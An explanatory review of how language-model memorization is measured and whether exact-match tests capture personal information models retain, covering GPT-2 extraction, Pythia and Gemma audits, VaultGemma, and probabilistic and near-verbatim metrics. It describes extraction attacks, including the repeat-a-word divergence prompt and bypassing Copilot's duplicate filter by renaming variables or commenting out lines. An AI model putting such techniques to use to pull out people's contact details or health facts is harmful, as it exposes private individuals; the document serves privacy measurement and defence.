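# Do exact-match memorization metrics capture what language models retain about people?

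## What can it mean for a model to retain something about a person?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the public web, and a good deal of that writing is about real people. Trained models sometimes reproduce pieces of this writing, which researchers call memorization. They usually measure it with an exact-match metric, which counts a passage as memorized only if the model reproduces it word for word. But a single fact about a person can appear in many wordings and many documents, so a test for passages may not capture what a model retains about people.

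Most research has not addressed that doubt. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from a decade of leading conferences and found that 48.4% dealt with models leaking their training data. Less than 8% dealt with models inferring personal attributes, models gathering scattered public details, or AI agents leaking information they can access.

### How a model holds its training text

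A model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably assign the highest probability to "time" after "once upon a". A separate procedure then picks one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Other procedures draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different outputs.

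The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that precedes it. For a prompt *p* and a continuation *s* of *n* tokens:

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid p, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

If a model gives each of five tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.59. Greedy decoding would output it every time, and random sampling would output it about six times in ten.

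These probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly parts of the network influence one another. Training compares the model's prediction at each point in a passage with the token that actually came next, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. If the passage is a news story about someone, training makes the story's words, in that order, a little more probable, but leaves no separate record of the story.

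OpenAI tells the public that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data (OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*). That is a fair description of the format, since nobody can open the weights and find a file, but it is a poor guide to what the models can output. Cooper and Grimmelmann reproduce an example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in which GPT-4's output matches a *Times* article for paragraphs, with only scattered words changed.

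A model can store only a limited amount of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the limit at about 3.6 bits per weight. The estimate comes from models trained on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so anything a model predicts better than chance must be stored. The paper also mentions a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. If the estimate holds at that size (the paper's own models had at most 1.5 billion weights), such a model could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. That is too little to store a copy of everything, but it is an average, and a model could store a few passages whole and almost nothing of most others.

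Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given half a news story, it generates a second half. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This later training also changes what the model outputs about people. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private or sensitive information about individuals.

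A chat product adds still more software around the model, such as content filters, web search and, often, a "memory" feature that carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, warn against confusing that feature with memorization. Someone can look in a memory feature for personal data and remove it, but the model's weights have no place where they can do this.

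### Ines Varga, and five ways to come by a fact about her

Ines Varga is an invented nurse. Suppose that a model's training data includes three documents about her:

- a local newspaper article with the sentence "Doctors told Ines Varga in 2019 that she had epilepsy, and she has not driven since";
- a post on a gardening forum, under her own name, in which she mentions watering her tomatoes after night shifts;
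- the results page of a 10-kilometre race, which lists her age, 43, and her club, Tarn Valley Harriers.

None of them mentions that she is a nurse.

In word-for-word completion, someone gives the model the words "Doctors told Ines Varga in 2019 that she", for example, and it continues with "had epilepsy, and she has not driven since". Researchers use "prefix" for the opening words and "suffix" for the words the model must reproduce. An exact-match metric measures only this behaviour.

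Now suppose someone asks, "Does Ines Varga have a neurological condition?" and the model outputs "Yes, epilepsy." This reveals her diagnosis, even though the name of the illness is the only part of the exchange that matches the newspaper's sentence. This is paraphrased recall, in which the model outputs a fact from its training data in different words.

Aggregation means combining facts that were scattered over several documents. A model asked for a short profile might write that Ines Varga is 43, runs for Tarn Valley Harriers, works nights and has epilepsy. Each detail was already public, but no document had put them together, and they can harm her more together than separately. Lack of sleep can bring on seizures, so an employer who would ignore either the night shifts or the epilepsy might object to the combination. Aggregation can also produce a false profile if the details belong to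 two women with the same name.

A model could also reveal Ines's job by inferring it. Suppose she writes an unsigned post, which no model has trained on, about a late handover, twelve hours on her feet and a call bell that kept ringing. A colleague who suspects that she wrote it pastes it into a chat window and asks what the author does for a living. The model outputs "Probably a nurse." This is attribute inference, which means deducing something about a person that the available text does not state. The model's weights supplied only general knowledge about hospitals, without any information about Ines.

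Finally, a chat product with web search can look her up, find the race results and put her club in its answer. The answer would be the same even if the developer had removed every trace of Ines from the weights. Mireshghallah and Li give a real case in which ChatGPT's "deep research" tool, which searches the web at length, found the name of a person's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions. They classify privacy incidents by the model's role, and separate the model as a data store from the model as an inference engine and as a search engine.

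In practice, models combine these routes. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around real people, removed the names, and instructed models to identify the person. With web search, the five strongest set-ups identified the person in 47% to 48% of cases. Without it, three models still did so in 15% to 28% of cases, which required both clues from the interview and facts about the matching person in the model's weights. The rates would surely be lower for someone like Ines, who has only three passing mentions, because Wen and Li took their subjects from a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves publicly and link to their own websites.

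### Three questions under one word

"Memorization" has no settled meaning. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions based on exact copying, approximate copying, what a prompt can elicit, and how much a model's predictions change when a passage is left out of training. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and Bindschaedler, 2023) extends the term to facts, ideas and writing styles. When the subject is a person, the term tends to combine three questions that can have different answers: what the weights encode, what the model outputs when someone prompts it, and what it can infer from text it is given.

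Suppose a chat model politely refuses to answer the question about Ines's health. The refusal doesn't show whether her diagnosis is in the weights, and a differently worded prompt might bring it out. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount an experiment of this kind, in which researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the output often drifted away from the word, sometimes into passages of unrelated training text. OpenAI had claimed that its later training taught the models to avoid reproducing training text. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view is that the text was in the weights all along and the odd prompt only revealed it.

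A model can also fail to produce a fact it retains even when it doesn't refuse to answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) asked three models factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared, although a classifier using the models' internal activity ranked it above every wrong answer.

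The third question is more about the prompt than the training data. A model can draw conclusions from any text that a user pastes in or a search tool retrieves. Here too, the model can have information about a person that its output doesn't reveal. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, some set-ups never named the right person, even though their searches had found that person for as many as 62% of the interviews.

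### A vocabulary drawn for copyright

The most careful attempt to separate the weights from the output comes from law. Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, define three terms:

- A model has *memorized* a piece of training data if it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.
- *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one.
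- *Extraction* is regurgitation that the user set out to cause.

If a reporter types in the opening of the newspaper article to see whether the model will finish it, and it does, the reporter has extracted the passage. If a student asks for help with a story that happens to begin in a similar way, and Ines's diagnosis appears, the model has regurgitated it and nobody has extracted anything. And if the passage is recoverable from the weights but no prompt has yet brought it out, the model has memorized it and that is all. (Machine-learning researchers use "extraction" a little differently, often for any attack that aims to retrieve training data.)

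Cooper and Grimmelmann made these distinctions to settle whether a model is a "copy" under the US Copyright Act, which is why they require near-exact copies. Copyright protects expression but not facts. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that a news article that mainly conveys facts is protected only against verbatim copying. Ines has no stake in the wording of the sentence, which belongs to the newspaper. The fact itself can hurt her, and a reworded answer discloses it just as fully without infringing copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann acknowledge in a footnote that one could also speak of memorizing isolated facts, such as social security numbers, but they set that sense aside. An analysis of privacy has to include it. Their separation of what is in the weights from what comes out is still useful for that analysis, but the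 requirement of a near-exact copy is not.

Haviv and colleagues object to treating successful extraction as proof that the model contains a copy. They argue that attackers supply knowledge of their own. To extract passages of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, researchers supplied other passages from the book. They compare this to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with prior knowledge, invasive techniques and effort. Their argument is about copyright, but it also applies to some extent to privacy. Anyone who can type out the start of the article about Ines probably already has access to the rest. Completion from a prefix may well show that the weights hold the passage, but it may also exaggerate what a stranger who has only her name could get.

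Cooper and Grimmelmann grant that a model's output alone proves little about memorization. They told ChatGPT to repeat a line from *Star Trek*, which it had very likely trained on, and then a parody about a diner that they had just made up. It repeated both equally well, so the repetition was not evidence of memorization. Extraction is different, they argue, because the output contains training text that the prompt did not, and because tests commonly require a match of fifty tokens, which is longer than a typical English sentence and too long to produce by accident.

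That argument depends on the text being long, and many facts about people are short. "Epilepsy" is only one or a few tokens. A model trained on no text about Ines Varga could easily produce it after "Ines Varga gave up driving because of her seizures; she has", because the prompt strongly suggests the answer. Morris and colleagues make the general point with an example from arithmetic, where a model can output the correct sum of two numbers even if that sum never appeared in its training data.

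One way a metric can fail is by missing information that the model retains. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models acquire facts, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing verbatim any document that contains it. A model could fail to complete the newspaper's sentence about Ines and still answer every question about her diagnosis.

A metric can also count guesses as retention. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) found that models can produce even long exact matches to text that was not explicitly in their training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) separates out the matches in which a model only fills in a predictable template, as it might with a page of race results. With personal details, the usual cause is a cue in the prompt that gives the answer away. A model that outputs "epilepsy" after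 any mention of seizures, whoever the patient is, has retained nothing about Ines Varga, but a careless test would still score the output as a leak.

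## How do exact-match metrics work, and what have they found about personal data?

Researchers call the standard exact-match test discoverable extraction. Whoever runs it needs access to both the model and its training data. The usual version has four steps:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens (roughly 75 English words) from the training data.
2. Split it into a prefix, the first 50 tokens, and a suffix, the last 50.
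3. Give the model the prefix and let it generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the suffix. The passage counts as memorized only if all 50 tokens match.

A program repeats this for thousands or millions of passages, and the share that match is the memorization rate.

Suppose the program picks a passage from the newspaper article about Ines Varga, and the words "had epilepsy" fall in the suffix. The model has to reproduce the whole suffix exactly. If the newspaper has "she has not driven since" and the model outputs "she has not driven a car since", the passage counts as not memorized, even though the model gave the diagnosis correctly. If "had epilepsy" is in the prefix instead and the model correctly completes the rest of the paragraph, the passage counts as memorized, but the output reveals nothing about her health that wasn't already in the prefix.

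The definitions behind the test go back to an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, called a string *s* of *N* tokens extractable if there is some prompt *c* after which it is the model's most probable continuation of that length:

$$s = \arg\max_{s' :\, |s'| = N} P(s' \mid c)$$

Searching every possible sequence would take far too long, so in practice the researchers let the model generate text in the ordinary way. A string is *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and appears in at most *k* training documents. A model may well memorize a common software licence, but this harms nobody because thousands of web pages carry it. The researchers worried about strings with low values of *k*, such as a home phone number that appeared on only one page (*k* = 1).

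Later work also specified the prompt. A suffix is *k-extractible* if the model produces it by greedy decoding from the *k* tokens that precede it in the training data. Here *k* is the length of the prefix, not the number of documents, so the four-step test above checks whether a passage is 50-extractible.

The choice of prompt matters a great deal for privacy. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a model outputs when prompted with its training data from what an attacker without that data could get.

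It's easy to see why the field settled on this test. It is cheap, because a program can compare two strings without any human judgement, and it is repeatable, because greedy decoding always gives the same output. A long match is also very hard to produce by luck. A model that guessed each token of an unfamiliar passage correctly half the time would get 50 in a row with a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. (Licences, lists and other formulaic text are much easier to guess.)

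But a test that strict also throws away near misses. Suppose that a model's top choice is the right token 95% of the time, and that its errors fall at random. It would complete the whole suffix only about 8% of the time:

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

The same model would get any particular run of five tokens right 77% of the time, and five tokens are enough for a diagnosis or a surname. The 95% is how often the model's top choice is correct. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding would output the whole suffix every time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would differ, but a model can fail this test on most passages and still output most of the short facts in them.

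### Names and phone numbers from GPT-2

In 2020 many researchers assumed that large models didn't memorize much, because the models predicted new text almost as well as their training text. This suggested that they had learned general patterns. Carlini and colleagues set out to extract training data from GPT-2. OpenAI had never released that data, so they couldn't use passages from it as prefixes.

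They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each. A third were prompted with a snippet of web text, five to ten tokens long, and the rest with only a marker for the start of a text. Then they ranked the results by how likely each was to contain memorized text. A high probability from GPT-2 was a poor sign, because the model also gave high probabilities to trivial text, such as the same phrase over and over. It worked better to look for text that GPT-2 predicted easily but that a smaller model predicted poorly or a file-compression program could barely shorten.

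They picked 1,800 of the top-ranked texts, searched the web for each one, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found 604 memorized examples. Most were news, log files, licences and similar text, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half for private people and half for businesses. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one training document. Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from the web pages it came from.

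This result is hard to turn into a rate. The 604 examples are 33.5% of the texts that the researchers checked and 0.1% of those that GPT-2 generated. Nasr and colleagues estimate that the attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. None of these percentages is the probability that GPT-2 had memorized a given person's phone number.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Greedy decoding gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly after "3.14159" and the first 799 after "pi is 3.14159". Carlini and colleagues had found 273 of the memorized texts by prompting with web snippets. None of these came back reliably when they reused the same snippet, but nearly all did when they supplied all the text before the memorized part. They concluded that their attack vastly underestimated what GPT-2 had memorized. A long, genuine prefix is therefore a strong prompt and a good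 choice for a test, but a failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the text isn't in the weights.

Repetition and model size also affected what GPT-2 reproduced. One training document listed web addresses, some of them many times. Of the addresses the researchers tested, the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every one that occurred at least 33 times, and the smallest version, given the same prompt, reproduced none of them.

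In one of the more disturbing outputs, GPT-2 generated a news story about a real murder from 2013 and falsely named a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. An exact-match metric could count the memorized fragments in that story as successes, but it cannot detect that the accusation was false.

### Email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers

Most text isn't about anyone in particular, so a memorization rate over all text can't show much about personal data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested only personal data. They used the Pythia models, which come in many sizes and were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They wrote search rules to find contact details and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet), checked samples of the results by hand, and were left with 483 genuine instances.

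For each instance, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the preceding text from the training document and used greedy decoding. The model succeeded only if it reproduced the whole email address, IP address or phone number. This is still an exact-match test, but the target is usually much shorter than 50 tokens. The table shows the share of instances that each model reproduced.

| Weights in the model | Email addresses | IP addresses | US phone numbers | US phone numbers with "+1" |
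|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Over all 483 instances, the rate rises from 2.7% for the smallest model to 13.6% for the largest. Email and IP addresses account for nearly all of the increase. The percentages imply that the largest model reproduced 42 of 214 email addresses and 18 of 127 IP addresses, but only 2 of 61 phone numbers without the country code and 4 of 81 with it. The phone rates look erratic and can't show a trend because a single extra phone number moves them by more than a percentage point.

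Email addresses may also score higher because they are easier to guess. Many consist of a person's name and an employer's web domain, and both may already be in the prefix. The text before a phone number usually doesn't reveal its last seven digits. Subramani and colleagues didn't run a control for guessing, so the 19.6% probably includes some correctly guessed addresses as well as retained ones. Each correct phone number is therefore better evidence of retention than each correct email address, though there are few of them. The largest model got the area code right for 20% of the numbers without a country code, but the whole number right for 3%, and a mention of a city could give away the area code.

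They also shortened the prefix for the largest model, from 80 tokens to 40, 20 and 10. They scored each output by dividing the number of character edits needed to correct it by the length of the true string, then subtracting the result from 1. The average score rose with the length of the prefix, but it was still 0.34 with only 10 tokens. An output can get partial credit just for ending in ".com", so this doesn't mean that the model reproduced a third of the details. The experiment also doesn't show how many people's details a short prompt would reveal.

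The researchers sampled equally from five kinds of source, such as academic writing and dialogue, regardless of how much of the Pile each makes up, so 13.6% is not an estimate for all the personal data in the Pile either. It is still much higher than the rate developers report for random text.

### Memorization rates in model reports

Google has published memorization rates for several generations of its models. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, mainly measured exact 50-token matches. *Gemma 2* (2024) reported rates below 0.1% and described its definition of memorization as "very restricted" in a footnote. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reported even lower rates and lists other reports with similar audits, including Meta's on Llama. Google's recent tests also count a passage as "approximately memorized" if the output is within a 10% edit distance of the original, or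 about five tokens in fifty.

Some of Google's reports also cover personal data. *Gemma* charts memorization rates for personal and sensitive data. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google sampled over 700,000 training documents, ran the 50-token test, and passed the outputs that counted as memorized to a commercial scanner for sensitive data, which flagged nothing. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the same result, stating that any personal data was "below our detection thresholds". Both 2025 reports note that the scanner ignores context and raises many false alarms, so the method is more likely to overestimate personal data than to underestimate it.

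That is fair for the outputs Google scanned, but it scanned only those that matched the training text. If 0.1% of 700,000 passages match, the scanner gets 700 outputs, and if 0.01% match, it gets 70. So the fewer passages a model reproduces, the less evidence the scan provides about personal data. If a model outputs someone's real phone number in the middle of an otherwise wrong paragraph, the scan misses it.

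Google also tried a trick that had worked on ChatGPT, prompting the models 3,750 times to repeat a single token. The Gemini 2.5 models drifted into other text about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of such outputs from the Gemini 2 models matched training data, often boilerplate code or web content. This method is closer to what an outsider could do because it needs no training text as a prompt, but it can't target a particular person.

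These results are already dated, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists newer Gemini models, up to Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. For the open models, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorization rate. It states that Google filtered the training data to remove "certain personal information" and to reduce the risk of recitation. Filtering may well help, but without a test of the finished model, there's no way to tell how much personal data got through or what the model retained of it.

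### VaultGemma and the meaning of zero

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe a model with 1 billion weights that Google trained from the start with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. They ran the 50-token test on about a million samples of its training data and detected no exact or approximate memorization. Every earlier Gemma model showed detectable memorization, including Gemma 2, which used the same training data and older recipe as VaultGemma.

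A million samples sounds like a lot, but there is a limit to what they can rule out. If a fraction *r* of all passages would match, the chance of finding no match in a million random ones is $(1-r)^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

In a corpus of ten billion passages, three in a million is 30,000 passages. The true number could be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 30,000. VaultGemma's own training data is larger, at 13 trillion tokens, or about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens. The same arithmetic would allow 390,000 matches. (This is only a guide, because the calculation assumes that every passage was equally likely to be in the sample, while Google spread its samples evenly across different collections of text.)

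A random sample is less informative about any one person. A sample of one million passages from ten billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any particular passage. If Ines Varga appears in three passages, there is a 99.97% chance that the test includes none of them. Even if the average memorization rate is very low, the model could still have memorized her diagnosis.

Even if a model had memorized no passages, it could still retain short facts. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization of passages, but when Sinha and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it scored about 11%. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but the model had evidently retained some facts. Quiz facts do, however, appear in far more documents than a nurse's diagnosis does.

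Diwan, Wang and Alabi dispute the zero result in a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They argue that random samples consist mostly of text that occurs once, which models almost never memorize. They instead tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile and have only one possible continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and 12.7% within an edit distance of 10%. The exact rate rose to 9.8% when they allowed five attempts with some randomness, and fell to 4.3% when they lengthened the suffix to 75 tokens.

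They don't claim that Google's privacy guarantee is broken. The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues state that it treats repeated sequences as separate records. A passage that occurs on a thousand pages can therefore affect the model a thousand times. One of the examples in the workshop paper is the second half of a hash, a random-looking string of characters. Nobody could guess it, but it isn't personal, so the 7.6% isn't a rate for personal data.

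The different samples may not fully explain the disagreement. On the repeated passages, VaultGemma's exact-match rate was only about 30% lower than the 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, and VaultGemma's smaller size could account for some of that gap. In Google's test, the Gemma 2 models had a detectable rate and VaultGemma did not. Choosing less repetitive text would lower both models' rates, but it wouldn't obviously widen the gap from 30% to 100%. Perhaps differential privacy works well for passages with a handful of copies but poorly for those with thousands. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to VaultGemma's training data and took their passages from the Pile instead.

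They also looked for personal data without using training text as a prompt. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is", and in two cases it output details that matched a real person, one of them a council employee whose employer it named correctly. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, and it is weaker than "1% of queries" suggests. They built the prompts from six templates and ten first names, so at most 60 were different, and greedy decoding gives the same output each time a prompt recurs. They also had no control to show how often a common name and a plausible employer would match a real person by chance.

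## How much more appears when the match need not be exact?

Exact matching can also be a safeguard. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes programmers' code, has an option to block suggestions that match public code for about 150 characters. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found this option easy to get around. With it on, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when they translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot completed the function with French names. When they put a comment symbol at the start of each line, it output the whole function as comments.

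GitHub hasn't published Copilot's training data or the details of its filter, so the researchers built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo, an open model trained on the Pile. The filter blocked any token that would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data, and the model had to use another. To save memory, the filter covered only runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile. This made long word-for-word copies of such text impossible. GPT-Neo still produced passages that a reader would take for the original, with small changes such as a misspelling, a changed space, or "&" for "and". Many of these close copies were lists of numbers.

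A filter like this is even weaker against short facts. "Had epilepsy" is far fewer than ten tokens, so the filter would let Ines Varga's diagnosis through if a nearby word or comma had changed.

Ippolito and colleagues also removed the filter and measured how much an exact-match metric misses. They scored each output with BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, and counted a passage as memorized if it scored above 0.75. This method found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples and warn that it could count too many passages or too few.

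### Four versions of one test

The standard test requires every token to match, and it checks only the output of greedy decoding. Researchers can loosen either requirement or both. To loosen the match, they accept any output within a small edit distance of the training text, meaning the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. To loosen the decoding, they calculate how probable the training text is instead of checking whether it appears once. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, arrange the resulting measures in a grid much like this one:

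| | One output, by greedy decoding | Probability over many possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | Is the output identical to the suffix? | How probable is the exact suffix? |
| **Near-verbatim match** | Is the output within a few edits of the suffix? | How probable are all the outputs within a few edits of the suffix, taken together? |

The reports on Google's models use both measures in the left-hand column. The measures in the right-hand column are newer and change the results more than one might expect.

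### From yes or no to a probability

Most people don't use models with greedy decoding. Chat products usually sample their outputs, and a user can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates the extraction probability, *q*, which is the probability that the model generates the training suffix when given its prefix.

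A program feeds the model the whole training passage at once and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token. The model doesn't have to generate anything, and the calculation takes no more compute than the standard test.

If someone submits the prefix *m* times, the chance that the suffix appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

and the average wait is 1/*q* attempts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues compare a passage with a probability of 0.5, which takes about 2 attempts, with one at 0.002, which takes about 500. A greedy test can score both passages as extracted, with nothing to show that one is 250 times as likely to appear.

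The standard test can also miss a passage that the model would produce quite often. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion weights. Its top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second. Greedy decoding took the top-ranked token instead, and the output then diverged from the training text, so the test recorded a failure. If the model had output the second-ranked token there, its top choice would have been correct for all the rest. With ordinary sampling, it produces the complete suffix 16.2% of the time, so someone would need about 6 attempts on average, and 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of success.

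To see how common this is, the researchers tested 10,000 of the Pile's emails from staff at Enron, a collapsed energy company. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With sampling and no limit on attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Luck accounts for little of the increase. When the researchers allowed 500,000 attempts per email and required a 90% chance of success, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 4.4% of its training emails and 0.3% of emails it had not trained on.

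For someone who makes only a few attempts rather than half a million, the greedy rate can be too high. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3% of the emails had a 50% chance of appearing. A developer who limits how often a user can repeat a prompt may therefore see less leakage than the standard test predicts.

The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, so a developer relying on this usual metric would have chosen GPT-Neo as the safer model. But when Hayes and colleagues compared the two by probability, GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of attempts.

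Hayes and colleagues don't recommend a cut-off, because a probability that is harmless for a stock phrase may be far too high for personal data. They also point out that an attacker can check many sensitive strings, such as phone and credit card numbers, by other means. Low probabilities therefore matter. If a model outputs someone's real phone number once in 500 attempts, a patient attacker can dial the candidates until the right person answers. The same probability can leak almost nothing when the fact is hard to check, such as a diagnosis. If a model outputs "epilepsy" for Ines once in 500 attempts and various other illnesses the rest of the time, a stranger has no easy way to tell which one is true.

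### Adding up the near copies

The extraction probability is easy to calculate because there is only one exact suffix. A near-verbatim match can take an enormous number of forms. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues illustrate this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, which begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". They gave the start of the passage to Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, and looked at three of its possible continuations:

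- The greedy output is one edit away from the book, with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. Its probability is 0.1477.
- The exact text of the book has a probability of 0.1431.
- Another version, two edits away, has a probability of 0.0671.

The standard test counts this passage as not memorized, because of the ellipsis. The exact extraction probability is better, but it implies that the passage leaks only one time in seven. Any reader would recognise all three continuations as the same passage, and together they have a probability of

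$$0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579$$

The model can also produce many other close versions of this passage. The researchers searched for all versions within five edits and found a total probability of at least 0.716, so the model outputs the passage in some recognisable form at least seven times in ten.

They couldn't check every version. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a suffix of 50. Sampling is slow as well, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 outputs per passage. Their solution adapts beam search, an old method for finding probable sequences:

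1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations and discard the rest.
3. Extend each of those in the same way, and repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long.
4. Keep all of the final candidates, up to 800, and add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the training text.

This takes about as much compute as generating 20 outputs. The total can only be too low, because the search may discard some close versions. It rarely discards the important ones, because almost every token in a memorized continuation has to rank near the top of the model's predictions. To reach a probability of 0.001 over 50 tokens, a continuation needs a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token, and it can depart from the model's top choice at most nine times.

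The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, or about once in a thousand attempts. The table shows the share of passages that passed each test except the near-verbatim greedy test, which I left out.

| Model | Training text | Exact match, greedy | Exact match, by probability | Near-verbatim match, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 7.80% |
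| OLMo 2 13B | Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 1.88% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 2.57% |
| Llama 2 7B | *The Great Gatsby* | 0.47% | 1.21% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | *The Great Gatsby* | 0.79% | 2.46% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% | 32.3% |

Loosening both requirements multiplies the rate by two to six. The emails, the closest thing here to personal data, show the smallest increase. About two-thirds of that increase comes from using probabilities rather than from accepting near copies. The 16.07% that Hayes and colleagues found for the same model is much higher because it includes emails that would take far more than a thousand attempts. The *Gatsby* rates come from overlapping passages that start every 20 characters, so one well-memorized page counts many times.

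For Llama 2 70B, the search found 1,606 *Gatsby* passages that qualified only because of near copies. In 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero. The near copies had an average total probability of 0.086, or 86 times the cut-off. One passage reached 0.777 with text that differed from the book only in the space after a dash. Such differences matter little to a novelist's estate and even less to Ines, whose diagnosis is just as readable with a misplaced comma.

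An auditor can't account for near matches by multiplying a published exact-match rate by a standard factor, because the adjustment varies by model and text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated how much of each extracted passage's probability belonged to the exact text. For the Enron emails, the median share rose from about 5% in Pythia 1B to 62% in Pythia 12B, so the larger model reproduced the emails more precisely. For *Gatsby*, the share fell as the Llama 2 models got larger, perhaps because they had trained on several editions with different spelling and punctuation.

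### An identity number with two wrong digits

One wrong token can make the rest of a model's output wrong too, so the edit distance can be large even for a text the model has almost memorized. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), propose a measure called k/n-correction that avoids this problem. For each token in a suffix of *n* tokens, a program gives the model the correct text up to that point and checks whether the model's top prediction is right. The number of wrong predictions is *k*. If *k* is zero, greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix.

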